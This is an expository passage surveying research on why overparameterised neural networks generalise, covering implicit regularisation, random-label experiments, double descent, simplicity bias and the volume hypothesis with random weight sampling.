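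*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) proposed that gradient descent on two layers minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent components). That would put 1 in the missing place. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, refuted the conjecture with a four-by-four example and gave evidence for a different rule. As the starting weights and step size approach zero, and under some further assumptions, two-layer training is equivalent to a procedure that first tries to fit the data with a rank-one matrix and raises the rank only when necessary. Here a rank-one matrix fits, with 6 in the missing place.

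Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, showed that depth strengthens this tendency. With L layers that start balanced, each singular value σ of the product matrix changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/L). If two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01 and the loss is equally sensitive to both, they grow at the same speed with one layer. With two layers the larger grows 10 times as fast, and with three about 22 times. A few components therefore grow large enough to fit the data while the rest are still close to zero.

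They hid most of the entries of 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and trained networks of two, three and four layers to fill them in. Networks with three or four layers were much more accurate than those with two when few entries were visible, but all of them did well when more were visible. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) reports a similar result for 20-by-20 matrices of rank 2, which have 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom. Networks with three or four layers recovered these matrices from close to 76 random measurements, while two-layer networks needed considerably more, though still fewer than 400.

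This is a real advantage of depth, but it differs from the one Baldi describes. Extra linear layers without a bottleneck add no functions, so counting functions or equivalence classes can't explain why one network predicts 0 and another 6. The optimiser alone can't explain the difference either, since both networks are trained by gradient descent. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) attributes the selection to the combination of optimiser and model. Gradient descent does matter, though. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that guess and check does no better than chance on such problems when the layers are wide enough.

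These results concern products of matrices, and they don't establish that gradient descent biases ReLU networks towards anything as simple as low rank. A bias towards low rank also helps only when the true matrix has low rank. If the missing entry is really 0, the single layer gets it right and the deeper network is off by 6.

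## Experiments that scramble labels or change network size

Nobody can yet calculate which exact fit to the training data an ordinary deep network will reach, so researchers have turned to experiments. They have trained networks of different sizes on the same data, and trained the same network after replacing the labels with random ones.

### Oversized networks in the 1990s

Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, generated their data with a network that had 20 inputs, 10 hidden units, one output and random weights. They trained new networks with 10 to 50 hidden units (W from 221 to 1,101) to reproduce its outputs, without trying to prevent overfitting. Ten hidden units are enough for a perfect fit, so adding more would seem only to increase the risk of overfitting.

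With 2,000 or 20,000 training examples, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average test error, but they still had fewer weights than examples. With 200, every network had more weights than examples, and the best had 30 hidden units and 661 weights. Networks with five to nine hidden units, fewer than the network that generated the data, did worse. But none of the networks trained on 200 examples predicted well, and their test errors were more than eighty times their training errors.

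Training never found the perfect fit, though on average it came closer in the larger networks. Lawrence and colleagues expected the advantage of the larger networks to disappear if the small ones reached the perfect fit too. Their result is therefore as much evidence about how hard small networks are to train as about overfitting.

They also trained networks to recognise ten people from five photographs each, so N was 50. W ranged from 7,810 to 18,210, and the largest network, with 364 weights per example, made the fewest errors on 50 other photographs of the same people. Doubling the training time changed little. The conference version of this work, *Lessons in Neural Network Training* (1997), is subtitled "Overfitting May be Harder than Expected", but the 1996 report cites experiments by Müller and others in which networks with at most 256 weights overfitted strongly when there were few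 examples.

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets* (2000), Caruana, Lawrence and Giles compared networks with polynomials on 21 noisy points from a sine curve. A polynomial of order 20 fitted the points well but strayed far from the true curve between them, like the cubic in the first section. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights, about seven per point, stayed close to the true curve.

The next experiments covered seven harder problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a car. The number of training examples, N, ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of weights, W, from about 500 to 100,000. On three of the problems the largest networks did worse than smaller ones, but the difference was so small that it took many runs to establish. Choosing a network slightly too small usually did more harm than choosing one far too large. These runs used early stopping, which halts training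 when the error on held-out data stops improving, and some of the small networks needed it too.

To see why size mattered so little, Caruana and colleagues trained a network with 800 hidden units and compared its outputs during training with those of the best smaller networks. Its outputs were closest first to those of the best network with 10 hidden units, then the best with 25, then the best with 50, and so on. Stopping training early therefore gives a network whose outputs are similar to those of a smaller one.

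Overfitting also depended on the optimiser. On a simple test function, the conjugate gradient method, which is faster than plain gradient descent, reached a lower training error but overfitted, even in a network of the best size.

### Growing the network past a perfect fit

In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) examined what happens when a network is made larger than it needs to be to classify every training example correctly. They used one hidden layer of ReLUs and no explicit regularisation. On MNIST, with images reduced to 100 pixels and N = 50,000, a network with H hidden units has 110H weights. Thirty-two hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more units, and it did not rise even when W exceeded N. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs,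 with N = 40,000.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks do better simply because they can represent the true rule more accurately. They trained a tiny network, with four hidden units for MNIST, and changed every label to match its output. A network with four hidden units could then fit the data perfectly, so extra units could not improve the representation. With 2,000 training images, the test error still fell as the network grew past the size needed for zero training error. The same happened when they changed 5% of the labels at random.

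They suspected that training steers large networks towards fits of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights. They wrote that most exact fits in a large network would overfit horribly, but they didn't test that claim, since they looked only at fits that training had found. They also tried conjugate gradients and saw almost the same behaviour as with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. This result differs from that of Caruana and colleagues, who used much smaller datasets and different tasks.

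### The same network with random labels

The most influential of these experiments changed the labels but not the networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained four networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random labels. Two of the networks, small versions of Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at many positions in the image. The other two were fully connected. The table gives results without random crops or weight decay.

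| Network | W | W/N | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 35 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 24 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

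Every network reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels and matched or came close to that with random labels. After training on random labels, however, their accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues did not have to adjust the optimiser's settings for the random labels, and training on them took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

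Within each row of the table, W and N are the same for both sets of labels. The VC dimension, function-count capacity, functional dimension and function equivalence classes are also the same, because they depend only on the architecture. Yet Inception's test accuracy drops from 86% to 10% when the labels are scrambled, so we cannot predict the difference from any of these properties.

Suppose a theorem guarantees that the test error exceeds the training error by at most an amount that depends on the architecture and N but not on the labels. With random labels the training error is zero and the test error is 90%, so that amount must be at least 90 percentage points. The theorem therefore does not rule out a test error of 90% for the true labels. Baldi's criterion has the same limitation, because scrambling the labels changes neither log₂ E nor N × n.

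Rademacher complexity takes the images into account, since it measures how well the best-fitting function in a class matches random labels on a particular set of inputs. But it is close to its maximum for networks that fit random labels perfectly, so the resulting bound is again uninformative. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of an algorithm, also ignores how the labels relate to the images, but a useful prediction of generalisation has to depend on the labels.

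The architecture still matters. With the true labels, the small Inception network scored 33 percentage points higher than the network with three hidden layers, although it had slightly fewer weights, so W doesn't reflect this difference.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2N + d weights can fit any labels on N different inputs of d numbers each. They first project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide. Each hidden unit switches on just before one of the points and stays on for all later ones. Only the first unit is on at the first point, so its outgoing weight can fit the first label. The second unit's outgoing weight can then correct the output at the second point without affecting the first, and so on along the line. For a single output on the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes about 102,000 weights.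 The theorem proves only that such weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training can find exact fits to random labels.

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.2% training accuracy but only 0.11% test accuracy, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. Trained on the true labels, it reached 77.8% test accuracy with dropout, weight decay and altered copies of the images, and 59.8% without any of them. Regularisation helped, but the network still did far better than chance without it.

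That network did overfit, however. Its test accuracy reached 63.2% during training before falling to 59.8%. With weight decay as the only regulariser, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.2%. Zhang and colleagues saw no such decline on CIFAR-10.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained separately on the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones, so they belong to the same training-set equivalence class but to different function equivalence classes.

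### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found several signs that networks don't simply memorise real labels, or at least not in the same way as random ones, even though they can fit both. They trained a network 100 times from different random starts, for one pass through the data each time. With real data, the network classified certain examples correctly in nearly every run and certain others wrongly in nearly every run. The differences between examples were much smaller with random data. This suggests that real examples share patterns that a network learns quickly.

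In a further experiment, between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were replaced with random ones. The MNIST networks had two layers of 4,096 ReLUs, or about 20 million weights. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as it fitted the random ones. Over the same period, small changes to the pixels became more likely to change the network's classification, so the function was becoming more complicated.

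This fits what Caruana and colleagues saw in their network of 800 units, and it explains why early stopping helps when labels are wrong. It is also a clear case of overfitting in a very large network. Both peak and final accuracy fell as the share of random labels rose.

Arpit and colleagues found that some kinds of regularisation, especially dropout, could slow the fitting of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. They also found that noisy versions of MNIST needed larger networks than the clean version, whereas the old rule was to use fewer weights when data is noisy. They guess that a large network has enough capacity to fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, though, they saw no relationship between network size and held-out accuracy.

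### The peak near the interpolation point

Neyshabur and colleagues saw the test error fall steadily with width. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. A network with H hidden units had W = 795H + 10 weights, and the test error peaked near W = 40,000, or about 50 hidden units.

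The peak comes where the number of weights matches the number of equations. Each image has ten target numbers, so 4,000 images give 40,000 equations, and at the peak there were ten weights for every example. A network with as many weights as examples (W = N) would have only five hidden units and lie far to the left of the peak.

This count does not apply to every kind of training. Belkin and colleagues minimised the squared error, which reaches zero only when all ten outputs equal their targets. Correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest, which is why Neyshabur and colleagues could reach zero training error with far fewer weights than images. Belkin and colleagues suggested that a network might need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, but the Inception network that fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels had roughly 25 million.

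The training procedure also changed at the peak. Each network to the left of the peak started from the trained weights of a smaller one, used a step size that shrank during training, and stopped training as soon as it classified every image correctly. Networks to the right started from random weights, kept a fixed step size and trained for 6,000 passes. A rerun with random starting weights at every size gave noisier results with the same general shape, so reusing the weights did not create the peak.

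Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in larger networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections and about 11 million weights at its standard width. They gave 15% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then trained each version of the network for 4,000 passes through the images. As the width increased, the test error again rose to a peak around the width at which the network could just fit the training set, then fell.

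On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the ResNets showed a plateau, and adding wrong labels turned it into a peak. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared without added noise, as it did for networks trained to translate between languages. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think the peak depends on how far the labels depart from anything the network can easily represent, and does not require noise. They argue that labels changed by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect as random ones. This is plausible, but they offer it as a thought experiment.

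More label noise also moved the peak to wider networks, as did training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. W and N alone therefore don't determine where the peak falls. To locate it, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to N. Their definition takes account of the labels and the length of training, which the random-label experiments showed to be necessary. However, it can't be used to predict the peak in advance, because measuring the complexity requires training the network on datasets of different sizes to see which ones it can fit. They also had no principled way to choose the threshold for almost no error, and used 10%.

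They suspect that the peak arises as it does in linear regression, because fitting a few wrong labels distorts a network that can barely fit its data. In support, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped a lot near the peak.

### When more data or longer training hurts

Adding examples moves the peak in test error towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak can end up on it. In German-to-English translation, some networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Convolutional networks within a certain range of sizes did no better on CIFAR-10 when trained on four times as many images. More data can also make linear regression worse, by bringing N closer to W.

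Longer training can have a similar effect, because it lets a network fit more examples. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and then fell again during training. The test error of medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end, fell and then only rose. Small networks kept improving. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the second fall during training only when they had added label noise.

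Early stopping removes most of these effects. The exception was ResNets on CIFAR-100, whose test error still peaked when training stopped at the best point. With the best early stopping, more data never increased test error in these experiments. Anyone who uses held-out error to decide when to stop training would therefore rarely see these effects, which may partly explain why they attracted little attention for so long. Belkin and colleagues add that the peak is narrow, so an experiment that tests only a few network sizes can miss it.

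### How general the peak is

Later papers suggest that double descent was known earlier and is less common than it seemed in 2019. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before Belkin and colleagues, at least to work by Manfred Opper, and demonstrates it in a linear model and a ResNet18. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how vision transformers (image networks built on attention) or language models improve with size, and attributes its absence to early stopping and similar practices. The paper also questions whether W is the right measure of complexity for these curves. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) plots an effective number of parameters for the same reason.

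Recent repetitions of the width sweep have given more consistent results for the second descent than for the peak. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports experiments on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer and training sets of several sizes, in which only part of the double descent curve appeared. Once the training error reached zero, the test error kept falling as the network became wider, and it fell faster with more training data. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also found that networks past the interpolation point predicted better as they grew.

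*Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) argues that, in models that predict the time until an event such as a death, the presence and shape of a second descent depend on the error function used in training. Someone fitting such a model therefore can't assume that a larger network will recover from overfitting just because larger image classifiers do. According to a review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can describe the peak in test error rigorously for linear regression and models with fixed features, but the situation in nonlinear deep networks is more complex.

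The second descent is good evidence against the old rule, because test error often keeps falling long after W has passed N. The peak supports a weaker version of that rule, that a network which can only just fit its training data may do worse than a smaller or larger one, particularly when some labels are wrong.

### What else changes with the width

Widening a network does more than increase W. It also lets the network represent more functions, gives it more random features at the start of training, and often makes it easier to train. In the artificial task of Lawrence and colleagues, the larger networks fitted the training data better, and that alone may explain their lower test error. Neyshabur and colleagues ruled out one explanation by relabelling the images, but their wider networks still started with more random features.

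Experiments that change the training but keep W fixed get closer to the cause of good generalisation. Johannsen trained the same network with small and large batches of examples and found that small batches gave a test error 1.61 percentage points lower. They also led to flatter minima, where the training error rises more slowly as the weights move. Batch size affected the test error, but the comparison doesn't establish that flatness was responsible, because flatness and batch size changed together.

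Johannsen also removed 90% of the weights from trained networks, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The smaller networks came within 1.15 points of the full ones. The task evidently didn't require most of the weights, though they may still have helped, because Johannsen had to train the full network to find out which weights to keep.

Scrambling the labels destroys every relationship between images and labels at once, so it can show that these relationships matter but not which ones.

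All these experiments used a gradient-based method to choose the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues may be right that most exact fits are bad and that training avoids them. But networks of this kind may instead produce good fits far more often than bad ones, however the weights are chosen. To tell these explanations apart, we need exact fits found without a gradient-based method.

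## Experiments that draw weights at random instead of training them

Guess and check is the simplest way to fit a network without gradients. It draws all the weights at random, tests whether the network fits every training example, and draws again if it doesn't. No step favours fits that predict new examples well, so if the fits it finds do, the reason must be that random weights produce some functions far more often than others.

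The threshold unit with two binary inputs and a bias, which can compute 14 functions, is small enough for an exact calculation. If its three weights are drawn from the same normal distribution with mean 0, 27.7% of draws give the function that always outputs 0, and 1.5% give the function that outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for every other input. The first function's region of weights therefore has 19 times the probability of the second's.

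Suppose the training examples are (0, 0) → 0, (0, 1) → 0 and (1, 0) → 0. Only those two functions fit, and the data don't determine the output for (1, 1). But 95% of the time, guess and check finds a fit that outputs 0 there, so it generalises well only if the right answer is 0.

The volume hypothesis is that real networks and real data resemble the lucky case, in that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up much more volume than those that predict badly. This depends on equivalence classes differing in size, whereas Baldi's criterion counts them as if they were all the same size. Permuting and rescaling hidden units doesn't account for these differences. The threshold unit has no hidden units, and in larger networks the two changes enlarge most classes in much the same way.

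### A guarantee that doesn't depend on W

If some functions are much more probable than others, we can limit their test error without knowing W. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes a particular function, and suppose the function is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples. The chance that it still fits N independent training examples is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). Now allow each function a chance of δp of slipping through, where δ is a small number such as 0.01. Setting e^(−εN) equal to δp gives

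ε = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N

The probabilities p add up to 1 over all functions, so the chance that any function with an error rate above its own ε fits the training data is at most δ. Setting δ = 0.01 therefore gives 99% confidence that every function that fits the data has an error rate no higher than its ε. For a function with p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% at this confidence takes (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05 ≈ 1,480 examples, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion.

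*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the same idea in terms of guessing. A function with probability p takes about 1/p draws to find, so guess and check in effect chooses from about 1/p functions, however many the network could compute. If all E functions were equally likely, p would be 1/E and the number of examples needed would grow with log E, as in Baldi's criterion. When the probabilities are unequal, common functions need fewer examples than this and rare ones need more.

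The formula also separates real labels from scrambled ones, which bounds based only on the architecture can't do. Random weights fit N random yes-or-no labels with probability 2⁻ᴺ on average, so any function that fits such labels typically has a p of at most about 2⁻ᴺ. Its ε is then at least about ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is worse than guessing.

In a large network, the probability of any single function is too small to be useful. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, instead used P, the total probability of all the functions that fit the training labels. Their bound, one of a family known as PAC-Bayes bounds, limits the average error of a random fit:

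−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2N/δ)) / (N − 1)

They couldn't measure P by drawing weights, so they estimated it from the normal distribution that the outputs of very wide random networks follow. They then trained networks on 10,000 images, labelled by whether they belonged to the first five classes or the last five. On MNIST, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% and a bound of 13.4%. That bound corresponds to a P of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than the 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ chance of getting 10,000 labels right by tossing a coin.

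On CIFAR-10 the bound was much weaker. It was 48.5% for the convolutional network, which had an error of 32.0%, and 51.8% for a fully connected one with an error of 34.1%. The bound still rose with the true error as Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones. But the bound applies to random fits and the errors come from trained networks, so the comparison assumes that training produces fits roughly in proportion to their volume.

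### Measuring simplicity bias

These guarantees help only if the functions that fit real data are among the probable ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the probabilities in a small network of 2,001 weights, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one binary output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all produce different functions.

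Some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), or about 1% for the most common and 0.001% for the thousandth. Extending this formula to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰.

To measure complexity, they wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. All the common functions had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect it to change little when more weights are added to a network that can already compute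 nearly every function. If they are right, the extra weights shouldn't make a random fit more likely to overfit.

This doesn't yet show that the bias causes good predictions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does by varying the strength of the bias while keeping W fixed. They used ten-layer networks with 40 tanh units per layer and the same seven binary inputs, and raised the standard deviation of the random starting weights from 1 to 8. With larger weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so complex functions become more common.

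They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that picked at random, with equal probability, from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That bias was still too weak because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each falls as 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁴⁵ times as likely as those of complexity 10, although each one is much less likely.

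In another experiment that bears on the old rule, they set a limit on complexity, discarded every function above it, and then raised the limit. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, raising it further barely changed the error of the strongly biased network, but the error of the unbiased learner kept growing linearly. Being able to compute more functions did little harm when the additional functions were improbable.

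Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent proceeds, so the networks might differ for that reason instead. Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting what training would find using only the probability of each complexity under random weights and how well functions of that complexity match the target. The predictions followed the main trends in the trained networks. This is good evidence for a seven-input network, but it doesn't establish how much of a large image classifier's performance has the same cause.

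### Guess and check on a handful of images

Neural networks can generalise without being trained by gradient descent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes training one image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 others, all of which did far better than a linear model. But those 2 still search for a solution step by step. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check instead. They repeatedly drew all of a network's weights uniformly at random between −1 and 1 until it classified every training image correctly, and concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

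Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion. With each method, they collected 2,000 sets of weights for LeNet, a small convolutional network, that told the digits 0 and 7 apart in 16 training images. When the weights were drawn from between −1 and 1, the two methods had similar test accuracy, 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. When the starting weights had the scale practitioners normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

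The scale doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the classification. But it strongly affects gradient descent, because large weights give large outputs, and the error is then tiny as soon as every training image is on the right side of the boundary. An output of 20 with the correct sign contributes an error of about e⁻²⁰, or 0.000000002. The gradient is just as small, so training practically stops while the boundary is still close to some of the images. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random fits with networks that had stopped training too early.

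Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from weights that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost every network. Weights that fit the images and give test accuracy as high as gradient descent's must therefore take up only a small part of the volume of all weights that fit them.

Peleg and Hein also disputed Chiang and colleagues' conclusion that wider networks gave better random fits. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks with similar values of the error function, after dividing each network's outputs by the sizes of its weight matrices to make those values comparable. Peleg and Hein argued that this isn't a fair way to compare different widths, and showed that dividing by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input reverses the trend. They therefore relied on plain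 test accuracy, and found that widening the network improved the fits of gradient descent but had little effect on random fits. Adding layers made random fits worse, and either hurt gradient descent or made no difference to it.

These results count against the claim that the optimiser hardly matters, but they are consistent with much of the volume hypothesis. Guessing the labels would give 50% accuracy, random fits reach about 83%, and gradient descent adds another 13 points. Random fits also didn't get worse as the network grew wider, so the extra weights caused no overfitting even without gradient descent.

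### From 16 examples to 600

Guess and check soon becomes impossible as the training set grows. If a random network's label for each image is like a coin toss, fitting 16 images takes about 65,000 draws, and fitting 32, the most that Peleg and Hein used, takes about four billion. For larger training sets, researchers estimate the volumes with methods from statistical physics, in which the logarithm of a volume is an entropy.

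*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) drew weights at random for a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among the settings that fitted the training data, those that filled the most volume of weight space had very high test accuracy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied four tasks and found that typical networks drawn at random from those that fitted the training data generally generalised as well as networks trained by gradient descent, or better. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

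*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports a similar advantage in robustness. Networks that had learned modular arithmetic then memorised noisy new data. Those sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75%.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang's group because the two studies had used different amounts of data, so they tried amounts in between. Their networks have weights that can only be +1 or −1, so volumes become counts of weight settings. The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs, with 75,958 weights in all and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Pakman and colleagues estimated how many of these give each combination of training and test accuracy.

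They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the number of settings with each combination of accuracies. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate. If the new estimate is ten times as high, it accepts the move only one time in ten. Each step raises the estimate for the current combination by a fixed factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly in the right proportions, and the algorithm repeats the walk with a smaller factor to refine them. The longest run took 645 hours.

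The table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of exact fit with that of gradient descent on the full training set. The deeper network has a second convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing instead of digits.

| N | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion, random | Fashion, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
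| 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 32.4% | 53.6% |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 33.4% | 61.2% |
| 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 77.5% |
| 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 68.1% | 79.6% |

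The labels of 600 images carry about 2,000 bits, while the base network's weights hold 75,958 bits, so the labels leave the weights almost entirely undetermined. A typical set of random weights that fits all 600 labels still classifies 75% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Gradient descent can't be why most of these fits are reasonable, because the weights were drawn at random.

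Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy gap between the two methods shrinks as N grows. In the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. They conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce. But any such gap must shrink as both accuracies approach 100%, and the ratio of errors grew in the same network. Random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. The ratio also rose in the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell in all three on Fashion-MNIST. The conclusion therefore depends on the dataset and on how one measures the gap.

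The amount of data may not fully explain the earlier disagreement, because the tasks differed too. Peleg and Hein's networks only sorted images into two classes, whereas the tasks of Yang and colleagues included regression. Networks with binary weights are also unusual, and training them by gradient descent requires a special method. Greater width slightly improved random fits in five of the six comparisons here, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The effect of depth was mixed.

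### Width and depth in products of matrices

The effects of width and depth can be proved for products of matrices. An earlier example used a two-by-two matrix with first row (1, 2) and second row (3, ?), which a two-layer linear network with a middle layer of width k can represent. If k = 1, the product has rank one, so every exact fit has 6 in the missing place. As k grows, the four entries of a random product behave more and more like independent normal variables, so knowing three of them gives less and less information about the fourth.

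Alexander and colleagues proved the general version of this for any fixed number of layers, with linear units or units such as tanh whose output changes sign with the input. As the layers widen, a random fit becomes no better on new measurements than a random draw that ignores the data. With normally distributed weights, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. In the two-by-two example, every width of two or more gives the same set of functions and only their volumes change, so no one could have predicted the result by counting functions.

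Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, the largest singular value grows relative to the others with each multiplication, so the product is nearly always close to rank one. Such a product can fit the three known entries only if the fourth is close to 6. For linear networks and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad random fit falls at least as fast as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. The proof requires each measurement to combine many entries, and it rescales the random weights so that the product has a fixed size.

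They confirmed both effects with five-by-five matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. Randomly drawn networks that fitted the measurements did worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent with linear and tanh units did well at every width and depth tested. They couldn't run the test with ReLUs because random draws hardly ever fitted the data.

Peleg and Hein found that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalise worse as they get deeper. This is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem concerns targets that have rank one by construction, and products of many random matrices tend towards rank one. Nobody has shown that deep random ReLU networks similarly tend towards functions that distinguish a 0 from a 7.

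### The volume around a trained network

For networks too large for these methods, researchers measure the volume around a single solution. They move the trained weights in a random direction until the network's behaviour changes noticeably, record the distance, and repeat this for many directions. With a million weights, a region that extends only 1% further in every direction has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume.

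*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) applied this to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that a random draw from its starting distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained model. Their method samples the flatter directions more often, because without this adjustment it usually gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. They say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are, so comparisons between networks are more informative than any single figure.

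One such comparison used "poisoned" networks, which fit the training data but have also learned to do badly on other images. In a network with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, the poisoned version had the smaller volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they poisoned networks with wrongly labelled examples. This helps explain why ordinary training doesn't end at fits that do badly on new images, although such fits exist.

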